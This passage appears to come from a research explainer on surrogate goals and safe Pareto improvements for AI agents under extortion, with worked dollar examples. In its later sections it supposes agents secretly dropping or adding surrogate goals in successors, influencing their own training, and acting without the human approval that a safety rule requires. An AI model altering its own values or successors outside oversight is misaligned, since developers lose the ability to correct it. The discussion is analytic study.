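The firm gains from a surrogate goal only if threateners otherwise behave as before. A threatener might instead punish the firm for adopting the goal, or make more threats because the new kind takes fewer resources.

### Punishment for adopting the goal

A threatener that loses income when a target gives its agent a surrogate goal has a motive to punish the change. Baumann points out that the punishment would hit the original goal, because it is meant to deter a target that is still deciding whether to adopt the surrogate. That target doesn't yet care about surrogate goals such as platinum spheres or burned money.

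An unattractive surrogate goal alone would not provoke this, because the rival can keep threatening the advertisements and still average $80. The rival loses out only if the firm also changes something else, for example by letting its agent refuse more threats of every kind.

Even then, many threateners would gain nothing by punishing the firm. Running the advertisements costs the rival $100, and the firm may keep its new agent anyway. Punishment makes more sense for a rival that deals with many firms. Suppose the change cuts the rival's average result from $80 to $20 per dispute, and the rival expects 50 more disputes with firms that might make the same change. The rival could then lose up to $3,000. If every $100 of advertising does $500 of damage, spending $3,000 would do $15,000 of damage.

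The firm can tell punishment from an ordinary threat by what the rival demands. An ordinary threatener demands a concession, such as the firm leaving the market, while a punisher either demands that the firm drop the surrogate goal or does the damage without demanding anything and makes sure other firms hear about it.

Baumann's main remedy is to adopt the surrogate goal in a way that leaves threateners no better or worse off. But a rival that can't tell whether the firm has hardened its demands may punish it even if it hasn't.

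He also suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any tougher measure, such as a commitment never to give in, so that punishment for the tougher measure falls on the surrogate. This could work if the agent decides on the tougher measure, because the agent minds burned money. It won't work if the firm's managers decide, because they don't, and a rival that wants to deter them will run the advertisements. A rival that expects the tougher measure to follow may also punish the firm for adopting the surrogate goal.

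### More threats than before

If surrogate threats are safer to make or take fewer resources, more people will make them. Baumann thinks this would be bad for most agents, since threats leave the two sides worse off in total. He also imagines threateners teaching future targets how to adopt a surrogate goal, provided the targets adopt a version that slightly favours the threateners. A target that receives such help should check how much the threateners expect to gain.

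The calculation below shows how many extra threats a target could face before a surrogate goal made it worse off. The figures are invented for illustration, and none of the published models contains this calculation.

Suppose a target has a 10 percent chance of receiving a threat in any month. It concedes to 40 percent of threats, at a cost of $300 each, and refuses the other 60 percent, after which the threatener does $500 of harm. The target's expected loss is

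0.10 × (0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $500) = $42 a month.

If a surrogate goal deflects every threat, each threat costs the target an average of 0.4 × $300 = $120. The target is then better off as long as the chance of a threat is below $42 / $120 = 35 percent. If the goal deflects only half of all threats, the average loss per threat is $270, and the limit falls to about 15.6 percent.

That lower limit assumes that new threats split between the two goals as the old ones do. But if the surrogate's low cost attracts the new threats, most of them will probably target the surrogate. If all of them do, and the old threats still split evenly, the limit is 22.5 percent.

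The margin also depends on how often the target gives in:

| Concession rate | Average loss per original threat | Average loss per surrogate threat | Growth in threats that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $480 | $30 | 16 times |
| 40% | $420 | $120 | 3.5 times |
| 60% | $380 | $180 | 2.1 times |
| 80% | $340 | $240 | 1.4 times |

A surrogate goal helps only when the target refuses a threat. A target that nearly always gives in therefore has little to gain from a surrogate goal, and even a modest rise in threats would leave it worse off.

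The calculation leaves out what threateners gain. Suppose each $300 concession is worth $300 to them. Before the change, the target loses an average of $42 a month, of which threateners collect $12 and the other $30 is damage. At the 35 percent limit, the target still loses $42, but threateners collect all of it. They can spend that money on threatening others, including targets without a surrogate goal.

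The calculation also leaves out losses to third parties. Some of these shrink when threateners switch to the surrogate, because burning money doesn't mislead customers the way a smear campaign can. Others grow if the threatener uses its gains against other targets. The calculation also ignores the cost of building and verifying the agent, and it assumes that demands stay the same size, even though a threatener with cheaper threats can hold out for more.

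The warning sign is a rise in the number of threats, which a single target would struggle to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 35 percent with a standard statistical test, it would need about 43 months of records from before the change and another 43 from after. For a rise to 15.6 percent, it would need about 570 months of each. Targets would therefore have to pool their records.

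Making the surrogate threat more expensive can discourage new threats, but the surrogate then deflects fewer of the old ones. Baumann's work on private information describes this trade-off. Suppose a smear campaign costs $100 and carries a 10 percent risk of a $500 lawsuit. Its expected cost is $150, so the agent should respond to the burning of $150 as it would to the campaign. But an anonymous rival abroad may face no risk of a lawsuit. The campaign would cost that rival only $100, so it would go on threatening that instead of the surrogate.

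### An agent that changes its goals again

Yudkowsky expects an agent to leave a surrogate goal out of any successor it builds, and the monthly figures above can show how strong this temptation is. Suppose the agent minds the surrogate harm as much as $500 of real harm, threateners make as many threats as before, and the surrogate goal deflects them all. The table shows what the agent expects to lose by its own current standards:

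| What the agent does | What threateners then do | Agent's expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal | Threaten the surrogate | $42 |
| Removes it openly | Threaten the original goal | $42 |
| Removes it secretly | Threaten the surrogate, which the successor always lets them harm | $50 |
| Protects it with a new surrogate | Threaten the new surrogate | $12 |

With these figures, the agent has no reason to remove the goal. It would have a reason if the surrogate attracted more threats. At a 20 percent chance of a threat, keeping the goal would cost $84 a month, and removing it openly would return the loss to $42. The agent would also have a reason if it minded the surrogate harm more than the original harm. That reason is strong in Yudkowsky's example, because the designers make the added event the worst thing that can happen.

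The agent has a much stronger incentive to add another surrogate, which cuts its loss from $42 to $12, the same saving the principal made with the first. The principal isn't necessarily worse off, but threateners have to learn about the new goal and believe in it, and any that don't may go back to threatening the original goal. The new agent then has the same incentive to add a third surrogate.

A developer might notice an agent trying to influence its own training or the choice of its successor. A new version might start refusing surrogate threats while responding to original ones as before, which paired tests would detect.

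Baumann's answer is to fix the new values in place. He credits Johannes Treutlein with pointing out a drawback, which is that an agent that can't change its goals at all also can't make changes that would be good for reasons nobody has discovered yet.

Baumann thinks the problem may not arise for agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the policy that is best overall across the situations it might face, instead of the best action at each moment. If that policy includes taking surrogate threats seriously, the agent does so without adopting a new goal that could later be removed. But the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a decision to follow this theory in the future to be a commitment itself, and threateners would still have to believe that the agent will keep it.

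Yudkowsky considers a different fix, choosing an event that the principal doesn't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting the goal wouldn't prevent it. Burning banknotes already fits this description. Yudkowsky adds that the agent should care about the event only enough to prevent it when that is easy, or it would neglect its other goals. But then each instance puts little pressure on the agent. To get as much leverage as it would from threatening $500 of real harm, a threatener would have to threaten a great many instances, and might find the original threat easier to carry out.

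For early AI systems, he prefers to leave out any complete description of human values, and especially of outcomes that people consider worse than death. If a system can't tell those outcomes from ordinary failures, an extortionist gains no extra leverage by threatening them. This doesn't help the firm much, because its agent can't bargain over hostile advertisements without knowing that they are harmful.

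### Several targets with overlapping interests

When targets share an interest, the threatener may lose by switching to their separate surrogates. Suppose two firms use the same warehouse. A threatener demands $300 from each and threatens to damage the warehouse, which would cost the threatener $100 to do. If each firm gives in 40 percent of the time, the threatener collects an average of $240 and spends at most $100, so it makes at least $140. If each firm's agent has its own surrogate goal, the threatener has to make two surrogate threats, which earn it $60 each, or $120 in total, so it does better by threatening the warehouse.

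A shared surrogate goal has the opposite fault, because it makes threats more profitable. If each firm has its own warehouse, the threatener needs two original threats to pressure both and makes $120. If both agents mind anyone burning money, the threatener makes at least $140 from a single threat to burn $100.

Baumann proposes his distance-preserving mapping to prevent both problems, but he doesn't say how to measure the distance between two goals. The firms could approximate the mapping by choosing a surrogate for each asset instead of each firm. Both agents would mind if someone burned banknotes stamped with the number of a shared warehouse, and each would also mind if someone burned notes stamped with the number of its own shop. A threat to burn one kind of note would then pressure the same firms as a threat against the matching asset.

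But the firms have to use the same list, and each may have reasons to depart from it. If one of the two firms leaves out the shared warehouse, a threat to burn the warehouse's notes earns only $60, while damaging the warehouse still earns at least $140, so both firms are exposed again. Neither firm can spot the mismatch from its own records. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, but the measurement would have to cover the whole group.

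Threateners also often judge a target by the group it belongs to. Baumann's 2018 post gives the example of a fist fight, where an attacker aims for the face because people generally hate being hit there, and wouldn't believe someone who claimed to mind a light tap on the chest more. Much of the population might therefore have to adopt the same surrogate goal before threateners took it seriously, which Baumann suggests may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare in practice. Being judged as a group also makes the mapping harder to use, because threateners will find one goal shared by everyone easier to believe than many different ones.

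In the same post he points out that a punch can knock someone out and stop them from fighting back, while a tap on the chest can't. It seems hard to reproduce such effects credibly with a surrogate, so a threatener that relies on them will stick with the original threat.

### Commitments that rule the goal out

An earlier commitment by an agent or its developer may prevent the agent from using a surrogate goal. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that committing too soon can lead to disaster when agents choose purely by expected consequences. He thinks building highly capable AI and letting it modify itself may create such a situation.

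The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may bind their successors before learning that their demands are incompatible. Each could promise to back down if the demands conflict. But the other might exploit that promise by demanding more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

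An SPI is still possible when demands are incompatible, because the successors could replace a real war with a mock one. The successors lose that option if the commitment also fixes what they must do after a refusal. A developer can check for this before approving a commitment and can leave the response to a refusal open, but the other side may then think the demand isn't serious.

A safety rule can have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who keep their AI under control by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The organisation proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the AI would have to decide whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and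 whether anyone was left to ask.

The developers might not need the exception if the AI could keep its values and just follow a rule for answering surrogate threats. They could also give the AI its surrogate goal before forbidding further changes. The prohibition would then help keep the goal in place, as Baumann recommends.

The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to turn a collection of such cases into a short checklist for developers and AI systems. It may drop the checklist if most of the danger comes from a general race to commit first, which is hard to influence, or from mistakes that people and AI systems would avoid if they knew about SPIs.

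The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that efforts to prevent hasty commitments might also excessively delay commitments that would support SPIs. This is one reason its planned tests look only for clear errors and not for broad patterns of bargaining. If parties wait, a conflict may break out before anyone has adopted an SPI. It may also be harder to get the other side to take part once one party has committed.

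Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical case in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. A country that expected to win would have much less reason to sign, so an AI system trained to put off every major commitment could miss the chance to make such a deal.
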